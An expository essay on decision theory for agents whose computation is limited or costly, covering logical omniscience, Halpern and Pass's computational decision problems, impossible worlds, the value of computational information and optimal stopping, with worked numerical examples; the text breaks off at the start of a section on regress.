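# Decision theory for agents whose computation is limited or costly

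## Decisions by agents whose thinking is limited or costly

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it can't be sure what its acts will lead to. In the standard version, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the agent picks the act with the best prospects, and the theory assumes that finding this act takes no time or effort. Since the 1950s, economists, computer scientists and philosophers have worked on theories in which thinking does take time or effort, or in which the agent can do only a limited amount of it.

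In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, Halpern and Pass (2011) describe a person who is asked whether a number is prime (divisible only by 1 and itself). He wins $1,000 for a right answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one, and gets $1 if he passes. If the number is 7, he can answer at once. If it has twelve digits and he has no computer, Halpern and Pass expect him to take the dollar, as they think many people would, though this is a guess. The bet also needs a small repair. Fewer than one in twenty-five of the numbers up to a trillion is prime, so a person who knew this could answer "not prime" every time and nearly always win. To prevent this, the questioner can pick a prime half the time and otherwise pick a composite number with no small factor to give it away.

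### What the standard theory requires

The expected utility of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability: p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …, where outcome x₁ has probability p₁ and value u(x₁), and so on. A rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a gamble with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. If each euro counts as one unit of value, the gamble's expected utility is ½(−10) + ½(20) = 5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the expected utility falls to zero, so the agent should prefer the even gamble.

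In the bet, a person who gives probability p to his answer being right expects 1,000p − 1,000(1 − p) dollars from answering, which is more than the sure dollar when p is above 0.5005. At exactly one half, he should pass, so the theory seems to support the man's choice to take the dollar.

Expected utility theory doesn't permit the agent to assign probability one half to the number being prime. Whether a number is prime follows from simple facts of arithmetic that he already accepts, and the rules of probability require an agent to be certain of whatever follows from the things it is certain of. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. An expected utility maximiser who meets it is certain of the right answer from the start, so he gives it and collects $1,000, however long the number is. The chapter *Bounded Rationality* in Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*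 has a similar example, in which an agent can win £100 by naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. Almost nobody says "181 and 457" in time, though anyone can utter those words and a logically omniscient agent would.

Savage raised the problem himself in a 1967 draft, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He considered a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether allowing for the cost of thinking could improve the theory or would lead to paradox, "as I am inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate".

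The standard theory also has a rule for evidence. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an agent should attach to a hypothesis H after learning some evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose a juror starts out thinking guilt and innocence equally likely, then hears from independent witnesses who are each right three times in four. One witness for guilt raises the probability of guilt from 0.5 to 0.75, and a second raises it to 0.9. A third witness, for innocence, lowers it back to 0.75. Each witness for guilt multiplies the odds of guilt by three and each witness for innocence divides them by three, so the juror should reach the same final probability whatever order the witnesses speak in. Real people often reach different conclusions depending on the order, which accounts for much of the interest in limited agents.

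One can defend the standard theory as an ideal. It describes how a perfect reasoner would think, and we judge real people by how close they come. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* compares this defence to mechanics without friction. But real people can fall very far short of the ideal. The same article cites a calculation by the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, on which checking 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency would mean going through about 1.4 tredecillion combinations (a number with 43 digits). A very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years. (The article describes these as pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs. The larger number is 2¹⁴⁰, the number of ways to mark all 140 true or false.) The comparison with mechanics is also imperfect because physicists add friction back in later, whereas many philosophers treat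 their results about ideal agents as final.

Another, more practical objection is that "come as close as you can" is sometimes bad advice. Someone who spends a month on long division to settle the primality bet has come closer to the ideal than the man who took the dollar, but it isn't obvious that he has done better.

### Good and Simon

The statistician I. J. Good is one of two people usually credited with taking the limits and costs of thinking seriously early on. He did so in a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951, published in 1952 as *Rational Decisions* (reprinted as Good 1992). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Good observed that applying the rules of rational behaviour takes time and effort, which real agents have a reason to economise on. A method that looks poor when thinking is free can be the better one when it isn't. According to *Bounded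 Rationality* (Doyle 1998), Good later distinguished "Type 1" rationality, the ordinary ideal, from "Type 2" rationality, which means making ideal decisions with the cost of deliberation taken into account.

In the bet, suppose a quick test passes every prime but also one composite in five. If primes and composites are equally likely, a person who relies on the test will be right nine times in ten and can expect 0.9 × $1,000 − 0.1 × $1,000 = $800. A full check is always right and earns $1,000. The quick test is the better choice if the extra time and trouble of the full check cost him more than $200.

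In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon sought a kind of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. His best-known proposal is satisficing, in which the agent sets a threshold, called its aspiration level, and takes the first option it finds that meets it. For example, a man selling his house decides that $15,000 is acceptable and sells to the first buyer who offers that much. Similarly, a chess player looks for a good move and stops when he has one. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions. Eight moves by each player might be expected to allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, but he found that he could get by with examining fewer than 100.

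### Programs and machines

Theorists who model agents whose thinking is limited or costly need a definition of thinking precise enough to let them measure it, and they borrow theirs from computer science.

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a program. It has a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape divided into squares. At each step it reads the symbol on one square, and the table determines what it writes there, which way it moves along the tape, and which internal state it enters next. Computer scientists generally accept that for every program there is a Turing machine that computes the same thing. The model is useful in decision theory because we can count the steps a machine takes on a particular input, the squares of tape it uses, and the rules it has. In this literature, "Turing machine" mostly means "algorithm".

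A finite automaton is a Turing machine without the tape. It has a fixed number of states, moves between them as signals arrive, and acts according to its current state, which is its only memory of the past.

This limit is severe, as the juror shows. To follow Bayes' rule, he need only track how far the witnesses for guilt outnumber the witnesses for innocence. But that difference can grow without bound, so a fixed set of states can't record it. Suppose he has three states: leaning innocent, undecided, and leaning guilty. He starts undecided, moves one state towards guilty for each witness against the defendant and one state back for each witness in the defendant's favour, and stays put when he is already at the end. If he hears guilty, guilty, innocent, he finishes undecided, because he was already leaning guilty when he heard the second witness. If he hears the same evidence in the order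 innocent, guilty, guilty, he finishes leaning guilty. This crude design gives too much weight to the latest evidence, and a better one might err in some other direction, but no juror with three states can keep a complete tally as the Bayesian does.

### Charging and capping

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, divide the formal work into two lines, both of which began with repeated games. Ariel Rubinstein (1986) let players use any automaton but penalized them for its complexity, measured by its number of states. Abraham Neyman (1985) instead capped the number of states, without penalizing complexity below the cap.

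Charged computation extends Rubinstein's approach. The agent chooses a program, and its utility falls as the program's cost rises. The cost needn't be a count of states. Halpern and Pass allow it to be running time, memory, the size of the program, or even how hard the program is to think of. Under a cap, the agent's utility depends only on the outcome, but it has fewer programs to choose from. In both cases the agent still maximises utility, but it chooses among ways of deciding, whereas Savage's agent chose among acts.

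As Halpern and colleagues point out, a suitable charge on states will make an agent choose an automaton with exactly N states, just as a cap of N would. Suppose the best automata with one, two, three and four states earn 0, 60, 80 and 90, and that further states add less and less. With a charge of 15 per state, the net earnings are −15, 30, 35 and 30, so the agent chooses three states. A flat charge can do this for every N only if each extra state adds less than the one before. If the second state added 10 and the third added 80, no flat charge would make two states the best choice. A charge of zero up to N states and a prohibitive amount beyond them always works, but it amounts to a cap.

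The two kinds of agent respond differently when the stakes change. If all the earnings are ten times larger and the price stays at 15, the fourth state adds 100, so the agent that pays for its states will use it, while the agent with a cap of three will still use three. An experimenter can therefore raise the stakes and see whether effort changes. An agent that thinks harder when more money is at stake is behaving as if thinking had a price, while one whose effort stays the same may have reached a cap.

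Satisficing differs from both, although people often confuse it with them. Simon's house seller starts with a high acceptance price and adjusts it as he sees what people will pay, without weighing the cost of further search against the chance of a better offer. Simon grants that if payoffs and search costs could be measured on the same scale, one could speak of an optimal degree of persistence, but he objects that the organism "does not in general know these costs". In an appendix he works out the seller's best acceptance price and finds that the seller would need almost complete information about future offers. A theory that includes the cost of computation assumes that the agent has beliefs about what its thinking will cost and how good the result will be, which is the knowledge Simon doubted real agents have.

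Spending resources on thinking also differs from spending them on information about the world. Standard theory handles information well. The value of a piece of information is the expected utility of the best choice after learning it, minus the expected utility of the best choice before. Good's 1967 theorem shows that an agent who maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule never expects to lose by looking at free evidence. *The Value of Knowledge* states that the theorem holds only if making the observation does not itself change what the decision depends on.

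But some help is valuable without being information in this sense. Halpern and Pass describe a safe that contains a secret number between 1 and 1,000. Learning the number is worth $1,000,000, and the safe opens to a combination of 40 binary digits. The standard calculation assigns no value to knowing the first 20 digits, since they don't make any of the thousand secret numbers more or less likely. Yet they reduce the search from about a trillion combinations to about a million, and plenty of people would pay for that. The standard calculation leaves out this value because an agent with unlimited computation could have tried all trillion combinations anyway.

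Halpern and colleagues argue that charging for computation and capping it can both account for some well-known human failings. An agent making the best use of limited means may give early evidence more weight than later evidence of the same strength (first-impressions bias). Two such agents who start with different leanings may move further apart after seeing the same evidence (belief polarisation). But a model can reproduce a pattern without identifying its cause, which leaves the question of whether limited computation explains why people do these things. Language-model agents raise a similar question more literally, because somebody pays for the text they generate before answering, and the theory requires their choices to follow that price. Charging for computation also leads to the paradox that Savage suspected, in which an agent has to decide how much to think, and deciding that takes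 thinking too. The paradox raises the question of where charging for computation breaks down.

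## Charging the agent for the program it runs

An ordinary decision problem has four parts: the states the world might be in, the acts open to the agent, a probability for each state, and a utility for each act in each state. To account for computation, Halpern and Pass add a set of programs, each of which outputs an act at some computational cost.

### The formal model

Halpern and Pass call this a computational decision problem and write it as a list of eight items, (S, T, A, Pr, M, C, O, u):

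- S is the set of states.
- T is the set of types. A type is what the agent learns at the start, and it serves as the program's input. In the primality bet, the type is the number.
- A is the set of actions.
- Pr gives a probability to each pair of a state and a type.
- M is the set of programs the agent can choose from (formally, Turing machines).
- C is the complexity function. C(m, s, t) is the cost, as a whole number, of running program m on input t in state s.
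- O is the output function. O(m, s, t) is the action that m produces on input t in state s.
- u is the utility function. u(s, t, a, c) is the agent's utility in state s, with type t, if the action is a and the cost is c.

The expected utility of a program m is the sum, over every state s and type t, of

Pr(s, t) × u(s, t, O(m, s, t), C(m, s, t)).

The agent chooses the program with the largest sum.

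Halpern and Pass let C and O depend on the state so that the agent can be unsure of them, even though what a program prints on a given input, and how many steps it takes, are mathematical facts that don't depend on how the world is. If an agent gives probability 2/3 to a program finishing in time, then the states in which it finishes in time have a total probability of 2/3.

### Betting on primes

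Halpern and Pass work through a rescaled version of the primality bet, in which the number is below 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion). A right answer pays 10 and passing pays 1, minus the cost of the program in each case. The cost is 0 if the program finishes within 2²⁰ steps (about a million) and 10 if it takes longer, so it works as a deadline. A program that is always right but always late nets 10 − 10 = 0, so the agent would rather pass at once and keep 1.

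They don't give the payoff for a wrong answer in this version. If the loss is as large as the prize, as it was in the dollar bet, a wrong answer has a utility of −10. A program that meets the deadline and is right with probability q then has an expected utility of 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10, which is higher than that of passing when q is above 0.55.

Suppose first that every number below 2⁴⁰ is equally likely. According to *Number of primes <= 2^n*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), 41,203,088,796 of them are prime, or about 3.75%. A program that prints "not prime" without reading the number is therefore right 96.25% of the time. Its expected utility is 9.25, and no program's could be higher than 10. An agent who can choose this program therefore has very little reason to look for a better one, even though using it means saying that 7 is composite.

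The missing payoff matters because if a wrong answer cost L instead of 10, always saying "not prime" would earn about 9.63 − 0.0375L, and passing would be better only if L were above about 230. Halpern and Pass's *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) gives another version of the bet, with a penalty of 1,000 for a wrong answer, a prize of 2 for a right one and 1 for passing. The number in that version is odd and lies between 2¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰¹. Roughly 2.9% of such numbers are prime, so an agent who always said "not prime" would lose about 27 on average, and passing is clearly better.

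With the smaller numbers, if half the cases are primes, a program that always gives the same answer is right half the time and earns 0, so passing, which earns 1, is better. Guessing earns 5 − L/2, so passing is better only if the penalty L is more than 8. Halpern and Pass say that with an even split the agent's best program is unlikely to earn much more than 1.

That is too pessimistic unless the questioner also leaves out composites with small factors, as in the repaired bet. If he picks composites at random, about 76% of them will be divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A program could try those three divisors, print "not prime" if one divides the number, and print "prime" otherwise. It would be right about 88% of the time and earn about 7.6. So the best program depends heavily on which inputs the agent expects, as well as on the price of computing.

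### The program that just prints the answer

In these calculations the agent picks a program before he sees the number. Suppose instead that he picks it afterwards and the number is 82,717, which is 181 × 457. One of the programs in M prints "not prime" and stops. It is right on this input and takes almost no time, so no program does better, and an agent who maximises expected utility will choose it. If the number had been prime, he would have chosen the program that prints "prime". Charging for computation then achieves nothing, because the agent always gets the right answer with almost no computation.

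Halpern and Pass raise this objection themselves. In *Algorithmic Rationality* they give an example in which an agent can say whether a number is prime or pass, and the best program depends on whether the agent chooses it before or after seeing the number. Any program that actually tests for primality incurs a penalty of 2 for its running time, and only programs that print a fixed answer avoid it. An agent who must choose before seeing the number should therefore choose the program that always passes, which earns 1, while an agent who chooses afterwards can pick the program that prints the correct answer and earn 2.

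In the standard theory the timing makes no difference, because the best overall strategy assigns the best act to each input, and an agent loses nothing by settling on that strategy in advance. An agent that is charged for computation can lose something. A single program that gives the best act for every input has to work out what that act is, which may use more computation than the answer is worth.

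One reply is to require the agent to choose a program before he sees the input. This is natural for an engineer whose software will process millions of numbers, but less so for the man in the bet, who has to decide about one twelve-digit number in front of him. It also makes his best answer depend on the other numbers the questioner might have picked, which is why an agent can end up calling 7 composite.

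The reply also doesn't completely rule out free answers. Suppose the complexity function measures only running time. Then a program can contain a table with the right answer for every number below 2⁴⁰. It reads the 40 binary digits of the input and prints the matching entry, which takes about 40 steps. The agent can choose this program before he sees the number, so the timing of the choice doesn't exclude it. To exclude it, either the complexity function must also count the program's size, or the program must be left out of M. The model permits either.

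Choosing a program in advance also assumes that the agent knows how each program will behave. Halpern and Pass say this assumption suits players with enough experience, from experiment or theory, to know what every program does on the relevant inputs. They also don't charge the agent for working out which program is best.

### States in which arithmetic is false

In the other reply, the agent still sees the number but can be wrong or unsure about mathematics. Halpern and colleagues introduce a function Prime(s, t), which equals 1 if t is prime in state s and 0 if it isn't. Although 82,717 is composite, S can include states in which it is prime. If the agent gives those states a total probability of one half, then printing either "prime" or "not prime" has an expected utility of 0. Passing earns a sure 1, so it is rational after all.

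His other options then also get sensible values. A quick test that he believes is right nine times in ten is worth 8, so he should run it. A test that he knows is always right but too slow is worth 0. The big table of answers is no longer a problem, because M contains many tables and he doesn't know which one is correct.

The same reply covers uncertainty about running time. Even if a program will in fact run forever, there can be states in which it stops after a thousand steps.

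In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass describe the device a little differently. They add two states of nature, "composite" and "prime", and make the payoff depend on the state instead of on the number. A right answer pays 2, a wrong one now pays −2, and passing still pays 1. An agent who gives probability q to "prime" expects 4q − 2 from answering "prime", and passes whenever q is between ¼ and ¾. The state in which the agent wins by calling 82,717 prime still describes something that can't happen, even though this version doesn't require saying that a composite number is prime in some state.

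Logicians had used such states for decades. In the usual logic of knowledge, an agent knows whatever is true in all the worlds he considers possible. A theorem of arithmetic is true in every consistent world, so he knows every theorem. To avoid this, Jaakko Hintikka argued in 1975 for including what he called impossible possible worlds. Veikko Rantala later allowed worlds that assign truth values to sentences arbitrarily (*Impossible Worlds*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009). In one of them, "A or B" might be false even though A is true.

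The same article describes a dilemma for this approach. If impossible worlds can be any way, then describing an agent's knowledge with them is hardly better than listing arbitrary sentences he knows. If they have to obey some weaker logic, then the agent knows everything that follows by that logic, so he is still partly omniscient. Some recent proposals try to avoid both problems by letting the agent rule out impossible worlds as he reasons, so that after n steps he knows what can be proved in n steps.

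A version of this worry applies to the primality bet, because the eight items allow an agent to be certain that 7 × 13 = 91 while giving 91 an even chance of being prime. The model identifies the best program relative to the agent's beliefs about arithmetic, but it includes no rule for distinguishing sensible beliefs from silly ones.

The economist Barton Lipman had already argued, in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (1999), that one can't simply add impossible states to Savage's theory. He gave three reasons. Savage's agent has preferences over every possible bet, and a bet specifies a payoff in each state. If the agent can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits of √2, and thinks each digit could be anything, he needs at least 100,000 states. A bet that used to be a single payoff is now a list of at least 100,000, and the agent, whose mind is limited, has to compare all such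 lists. Some of the added states are also hard to justify. An agent who understands multiplication, but hasn't noticed that 200 × 1 = 200, needs a state in which the product equals something else.

Lipman's remaining reason is probably the most serious. Savage requires the agent to have sensible preferences given any event. Suppose there are three envelopes, and the event is that the first holds $10 more than the second, the second $10 more than the third, and the third $10 more than the first. It's hard to see what preferences among the envelopes would be sensible then.

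His own solution is to infer from the agent's choices which states the agent considers possible. Imagine a box that is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1 and otherwise contains $200. If the digit isn't 1 but the agent takes $100 instead of the box, we should describe him as considering it possible that the digit is 1, and add a state to represent that. The agent never has to rank bets over impossible states. But these states only summarise choices he has already made, so they can't help him decide whether a calculation is worth doing.

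Halpern and Pass avoid Lipman's difficulties because they don't try to derive the agent's probabilities from his preferences. They assume that he will assign a probability to a claim like "this program will halt within 10,000 steps". As a result, they give no argument that a limited agent's uncertainty about mathematics should take the form of probabilities at all. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes a similar complaint. It cites a 1991 warning by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald that nobody knew how to loosen the axioms for limited agents without exposing them to a charge of incoherence, and it observes that Halpern and Pass still used probabilities for the results of unfinished computations.

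Even if probabilities are the right tool, the agent still needs to know which ones to use. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, hold that no theory can tell us the odds at which to bet on a single open question such as Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes). They ask only that an agent learn from a long series of choices. In one of their examples, the agent chooses in each round between a sure payment x and a payment equal to a remote binary digit of π (0 or 1). The digits get more and more remote, so the agent can't compute them.

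Their criterion has two parts. First, the agent's estimates of what he will earn must not be too high on average in the long run. Second, he must compare his estimates with a large class of rules, each of which gives a choice and a payoff to expect from it. If a rule's stated payoff keeps exceeding his own estimate, he must keep testing the rule, and he may go on rejecting it only if its actual payoffs fall further and further short of the stated ones. If he can't predict the digits, the payoffs from the rule "take the digit, and expect slightly less than ½" won't fall short when he tests it, so he must eventually expect at least that much. The same is true of the rule "take the sure payment, and expect x". He therefore ends up taking the digit in nearly all rounds where x is below ½ and the sure payment in nearly all rounds where it is above.

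This gives some support to the man who assigns even odds that a number he can't factor is prime, provided he has seen many such numbers and about half were prime. It doesn't support his odds for the first such number, because the criterion lets an agent start with any odds.

### What computational information is worth

Halpern and Pass illustrate the ordinary value of information with an investor who can buy a bond that yields 1 for certain, or a stock that yields 3 with probability 2/3 and −4 with probability 1/3. The stock's expected utility is 2/3, so she buys the bond. If she could first learn the stock's yield, she would buy the stock when it will yield 3 and the bond otherwise, and her expected utility would be (2/3)(3) + (1/3)(1) = 7/3. The information is worth 7/3 − 1 = 4/3.

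The value of computational information is the same difference with programs in place of acts. Let q stand for what the agent might learn, and u(m) for the utility of running program m. The value is

E[ sup E(u(m) given q) ] − sup E(u(m)).

Here E denotes expected value, and "sup" is the highest expected utility that programs in M can reach or approach. (If M is infinite, it may contain no best program, only better and better ones.) The left-hand term is the utility the agent can expect if he chooses his program after learning q, and the right-hand term is the utility he can expect if he chooses without learning q.

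Because the agent can be unsure about mathematics, q can be a mathematical fact, such as which program tests for primes correctly. Suppose the agent in the primality bet is certain that some program always gives the right answer within 2²⁰ steps, but doesn't know which. Once somebody tells him which one, he can expect 10. If all numbers below 2⁴⁰ are equally likely and his best program without the tip always answers "not prime", the tip is worth 10 − 9.25 = 0.75. If half the numbers are primes and the composites are hard to spot, his best option without the tip is to pass, so the tip is worth about 9. In either case, the tip would be worth nothing to a logically omniscient agent.

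The clearest example is the locked safe, which holds a $1,000,000 secret and has a combination of 40 binary digits. Suppose the agent has time for 2²⁰ tries. There are 2⁴⁰ combinations, so his chance of opening the safe is 2²⁰/2⁴⁰, or one in 1,048,576, and the attempt is worth about $0.95. If he learns the first 20 digits, only 2²⁰ combinations are left. He can try them all and be sure of the million, so the hint is worth about $999,999.05.

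Each digit he learns halves the number of combinations left and doubles his chance of success, until success is certain. Until then, each digit is worth twice as much as the one before. The first adds 95 cents, the tenth about $488, and the twentieth $500,000. The twenty-first adds nothing, since by then he has time to try every remaining combination.

A similar puzzle arises in information theory. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that, by standard measures, a fixed calculation can't meaningfully add information to its input. They propose a measure for observers with limited computation, by which such a calculation can add information.

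The formula for the value of computational information lets the agent pick a new program after every hint, which raises the question of timing again. The timing hardly matters for the safe, because one program can take the 20 digits as input and try every way of completing them. In other problems, the agent might need a different clever program for each hint. Halpern and Pass therefore offer a second definition, in which the agent chooses one program beforehand and the program receives the hint as part of its input. (Without the hint as input, the value would always be zero, because a fixed program's results averaged over all possible hints equal its original expected utility.) They prefer the first definition for information, because someone who has just learned something important may be willing to think hard about what to do with it.

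The value may be hard to compute under either definition. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) proves that computing the value of perfect information is NP-complete even in standard decision problems with several stages, so no known method stays fast as the problems grow.

### Conversations and faster computers

A hint is the same whatever the agent does, but in a conversation he can choose each question based on the previous answers. Suppose he must guess a number between 1 and 100 and gets a utility of 100 if he is right. Without help, his expected utility is 1. With seven yes-or-no questions, he can halve the range each time and always find the number, so the conversation is worth 99. Six questions can divide the numbers into only 64 groups. If he guesses one number from the group the answers point to, he has a 64% chance of being right, so the conversation is worth 63.

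Halpern and Pass define the computational value of a conversation as the expected utility of the best program that talks to the informant, minus the expected utility of the best program that talks to a machine that never replies. The agent must choose its program before the conversation starts. That program composes the questions, interprets the answers and picks an act, and the computation for all of this counts against the agent's utility.

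If computation were free, a conversation would be worth as much to the agent as the most useful transcript he could get from it. Halpern and Pass use factoring to show why this fails when computation is costly. The informant multiplies two large primes and sends the agent the product. If the agent replies with the two primes, the informant tells him the secret number. Otherwise, the conversation ends. The best transcript contains the secret number, so it is worth 99. But as far as anyone knows, factoring a large enough number takes an enormous amount of computation. An agent who is charged for that computation may do best not to try, and then the conversation is worth nothing to him.

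He might also spend his money on a faster computer. Halpern and Pass define the value of a speedup as the increase in the agent's best expected utility when the complexity of running programs falls by up to a given factor, with everything else unchanged. In the safe example, suppose the complexity function counts steps and the utility function includes the deadline. A computer twice as fast allows 2²¹ tries in the same time, which raises the value of the attempt from $0.95 to $1.91. Learning one digit of the combination has the same effect. To match the 20-digit hint, the computer would need to be about a million times faster.

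Speedups also give a new way to describe zero-knowledge proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s. In these proofs, one party (the prover) convinces another (the verifier) that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, the prover can show that a number is the product of two primes while keeping the primes secret. Cryptographers make "without revealing anything else" precise by requiring that the verifier could have produced the same messages alone, using a program called a simulator that takes only moderately longer than the real conversation. Halpern and Pass prove that talking to the prover is then worth no more to the verifier than a speedup large enough to cover the simulator's extra running time, because with that speedup the verifier could run the simulator in no more time than the conversation would have taken.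 The theorem applies to verifiers who already know that the statement is true, never prefer to compute more, and are certain what any program will output and how much computation it will use, so it does not cover the agents for whom Halpern and Pass needed impossible states.

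## When to stop thinking, and the cost of deciding that

An agent that picks a program in advance is committed to however much thinking the program does. People more often decide when to stop as they go. Someone who has spent ten minutes on a chess move can make the best move he has found so far or think for another minute. The extra minute is worth spending only if it is likely enough to lead him to a better move.

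### Steps, strategies and programs

The value of computation is the expected improvement in the decision from one more piece of thinking, minus its cost:

E[ highest expected utility after the computation ] − highest expected utility now − cost of the computation.

"Highest expected utility" means the expected utility of whichever act looks best at the time. The value of computational information, described in the last section, is what being told a result would be worth to the agent. The value of computation is that amount minus the utility the agent loses by working the result out himself.

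In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (presented in 1987 and posted online in 2013), the computer scientist Eric Horvitz imagines a computer system in charge of an intensive-care patient who is having trouble breathing. The system has to decide whether to give a costly treatment, which depends on how probable a certain condition is. It estimates the probability by simulation. A longer simulation gives a more precise estimate but leaves the patient gasping for longer. Horvitz therefore multiplies the value of the estimate by a factor that falls from one towards zero as time passes. The product rises and then falls, and the system should act when it peaks, even though more time would still improve the estimate.

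If the patient gets worse, the factor falls faster and the peak comes sooner. A cruder method that leaves out some links between symptoms may then be better than the simulation, because it gives a usable answer earlier. If the patient's blood pressure suddenly drops, the best choice may be a stored rule that takes almost no computation.

Resource rationality is the view that we should judge a mind, and can predict it, by the best use of its limited computation. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set it out at length in 2020. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, review several models in this tradition, most of which evaluate a mental strategy, or general way of handling some kind of problem. People who can't recall a name, for example, often feel that they know it, and in one model this feeling helps them decide whether to keep searching their memory. A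 good strategy is to search longer when the feeling is strong, because the search is then more likely to succeed.

Bounded optimality applies to whole programs. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), start with a machine M, the set of programs that can run on it, and a set of environments E with a probability for each. V(l, M, E) is the average utility of running program l on M in those environments, and a bounded-optimal program is one with the highest V. For example, suppose the machine is a personal computer with eight megabytes of program memory and the task is to play tournament chess against grandmasters. Most of the 2^67,108,864 possible programs can't play chess at all. The bounded-optimal programs are the one or more that would score the most points on average. Such a program might still play badly in some positions, because it is judged by its average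 result, which includes the games it loses on time.

### A stopping problem

Halpern and Pass give an example that is simple enough to solve completely. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The agent can read signals about it, each of which is right with some fixed probability above one half. He gets 1 if he guesses the bit correctly and 0 if he doesn't, minus c for each signal he reads. Halpern and Pass observe that he will eventually stop reading, but they leave out the details. The solution below, a direct calculation for signals that are right with probability 0.7, is not theirs.

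By Bayes' rule, each signal for 1 multiplies the odds of 1 by 7/3, and each signal for 0 divides them by 7/3. The odds therefore depend only on the lead, which is how far the signals on one side outnumber those on the other. Because the price of a signal is also constant, if stopping is best at a certain lead, it is best whenever that lead occurs. The agent therefore only has to choose a number k and stop the first time the lead reaches k.

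When he stops, the odds in favour of the leading side are (7/3)ᵏ to 1, so his guess is right with probability

p = 1 / (1 + (3/7)ᵏ).

We can find how many signals he reads on average from a tally that goes up by one for each right signal and down by one for each wrong one. He can't keep this tally himself, because he doesn't know which signals are right. Each signal raises it by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. When he stops, the tally is k with probability p and −k with probability 1 − p, so its average is k(2p − 1). He therefore reads k(2p − 1)/0.4 signals on average.

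We can check this another way for k = 2 by grouping the signals in pairs. The two signals in a pair agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and then he stops. Otherwise they cancel out and he is back where he started. On average he needs 1/0.58 pairs, or 3.45 signals, which matches the formula.

| Lead at which he stops | Chance of a right guess | Expected readings | Net value if c = 0.04 | Net value if c = 0.02 |
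|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guesses at once) | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 1 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 3.45 | 0.707 | 0.776 |
| 3 | 0.927 | 6.41 | 0.671 | 0.799 |
| 4 | 0.967 | 9.35 | 0.593 | 0.780 |

For leads of one, two and three, the net values are 0.700 − c, 0.845 − 3.45c and 0.927 − 6.41c. A lead of two is best for any cost between about 0.028 and 0.059, so he should stop there when a signal costs 0.04. When a signal costs 0.02, he should wait for a lead of three. If it costs more than 0.2, he should guess without reading any signals.

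Deciding as he goes is worth something in itself. Suppose he had to fix the number of signals beforehand, at a cost of 0.04 each. His best number would be three. The majority of three signals is right 78.4% of the time, so he would net 0.784 − 0.12 = 0.664, compared with 0.707 for stopping at a lead of two. The flexible rule does better because he quits early when the first signals agree and spends more when they conflict. (Once he stops, he also ignores whatever evidence comes later, which is how Halpern and Pass explain first-impressions bias and belief polarisation.)

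### Looking one step ahead

An agent who hasn't solved the whole problem might consider one signal at a time. Before reading each signal, he works out the value of computation as if that signal were his last, and he reads it if the value is positive. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald call this the single-step assumption in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989).

In the stopping problem it gives bad advice. After one signal, the agent has a lead of one and is right with probability 0.7. The next signal agrees with the first with probability 0.58, which raises his accuracy to 0.845. With probability 0.42 it disagrees, which leaves him with a tie and an accuracy of 0.5. His expected accuracy after reading it is

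0.58 × 0.845 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.70,

which is exactly what it was before. The signal can't help because no result would give him a reason to change his guess: if it agrees, he keeps the guess, and if it disagrees, he might as well keep it. So by this method he always stops after the first signal, however cheap the second one is.

This mistake reduces his expected payoff by 0.047 when signals cost 0.04, and by more when they are cheaper. If they cost 0.001, he should wait for a lead of seven, which gives him an expected payoff of about 0.980 after the cost of signals. If he looks only one step ahead, he still stops after one signal, and his expected payoff is 0.699.

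Looking two steps ahead is better. From a lead of one, there is a 21% chance that the next two signals both disagree with his guess. If they do, he switches to the other answer and is right with probability 0.7 instead of 0.3, so the chance to switch is worth 0.21 × 0.4 = 0.084. He needs the second signal only if the first disagrees, so he will take 1.42 signals on average. Continuing is therefore worthwhile if a signal costs less than 0.084 / 1.42, or about 0.059, the same limit as before. But now he always stops at a lead of two, because changing his answer would then take three signals against it. In general, an agent who looks n signals ahead never gets beyond a lead of n.

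Russell and Wefald show that the single-step assumption is untenable in general, but they also used it in a program for the board game Othello that searches positions in order of estimated value. The program soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips lines of play that can't affect the choice of move. It examined significantly fewer positions, and both programs judged positions with the same formula. So estimating the value of thinking can help a program a lot even when the estimate is poor.

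The mistake disappears if the value of a step includes the value of the later steps it makes possible. Oh and Gobet describe a model of human planning by Callaway and colleagues (2022) that does this. In the stopping problem, though, the agent would have to solve the whole problem before deciding whether to read the next signal, and that calculation also uses computation.

### The regress

The difficulty that Savage suspected in 1967 can be set out in four steps:

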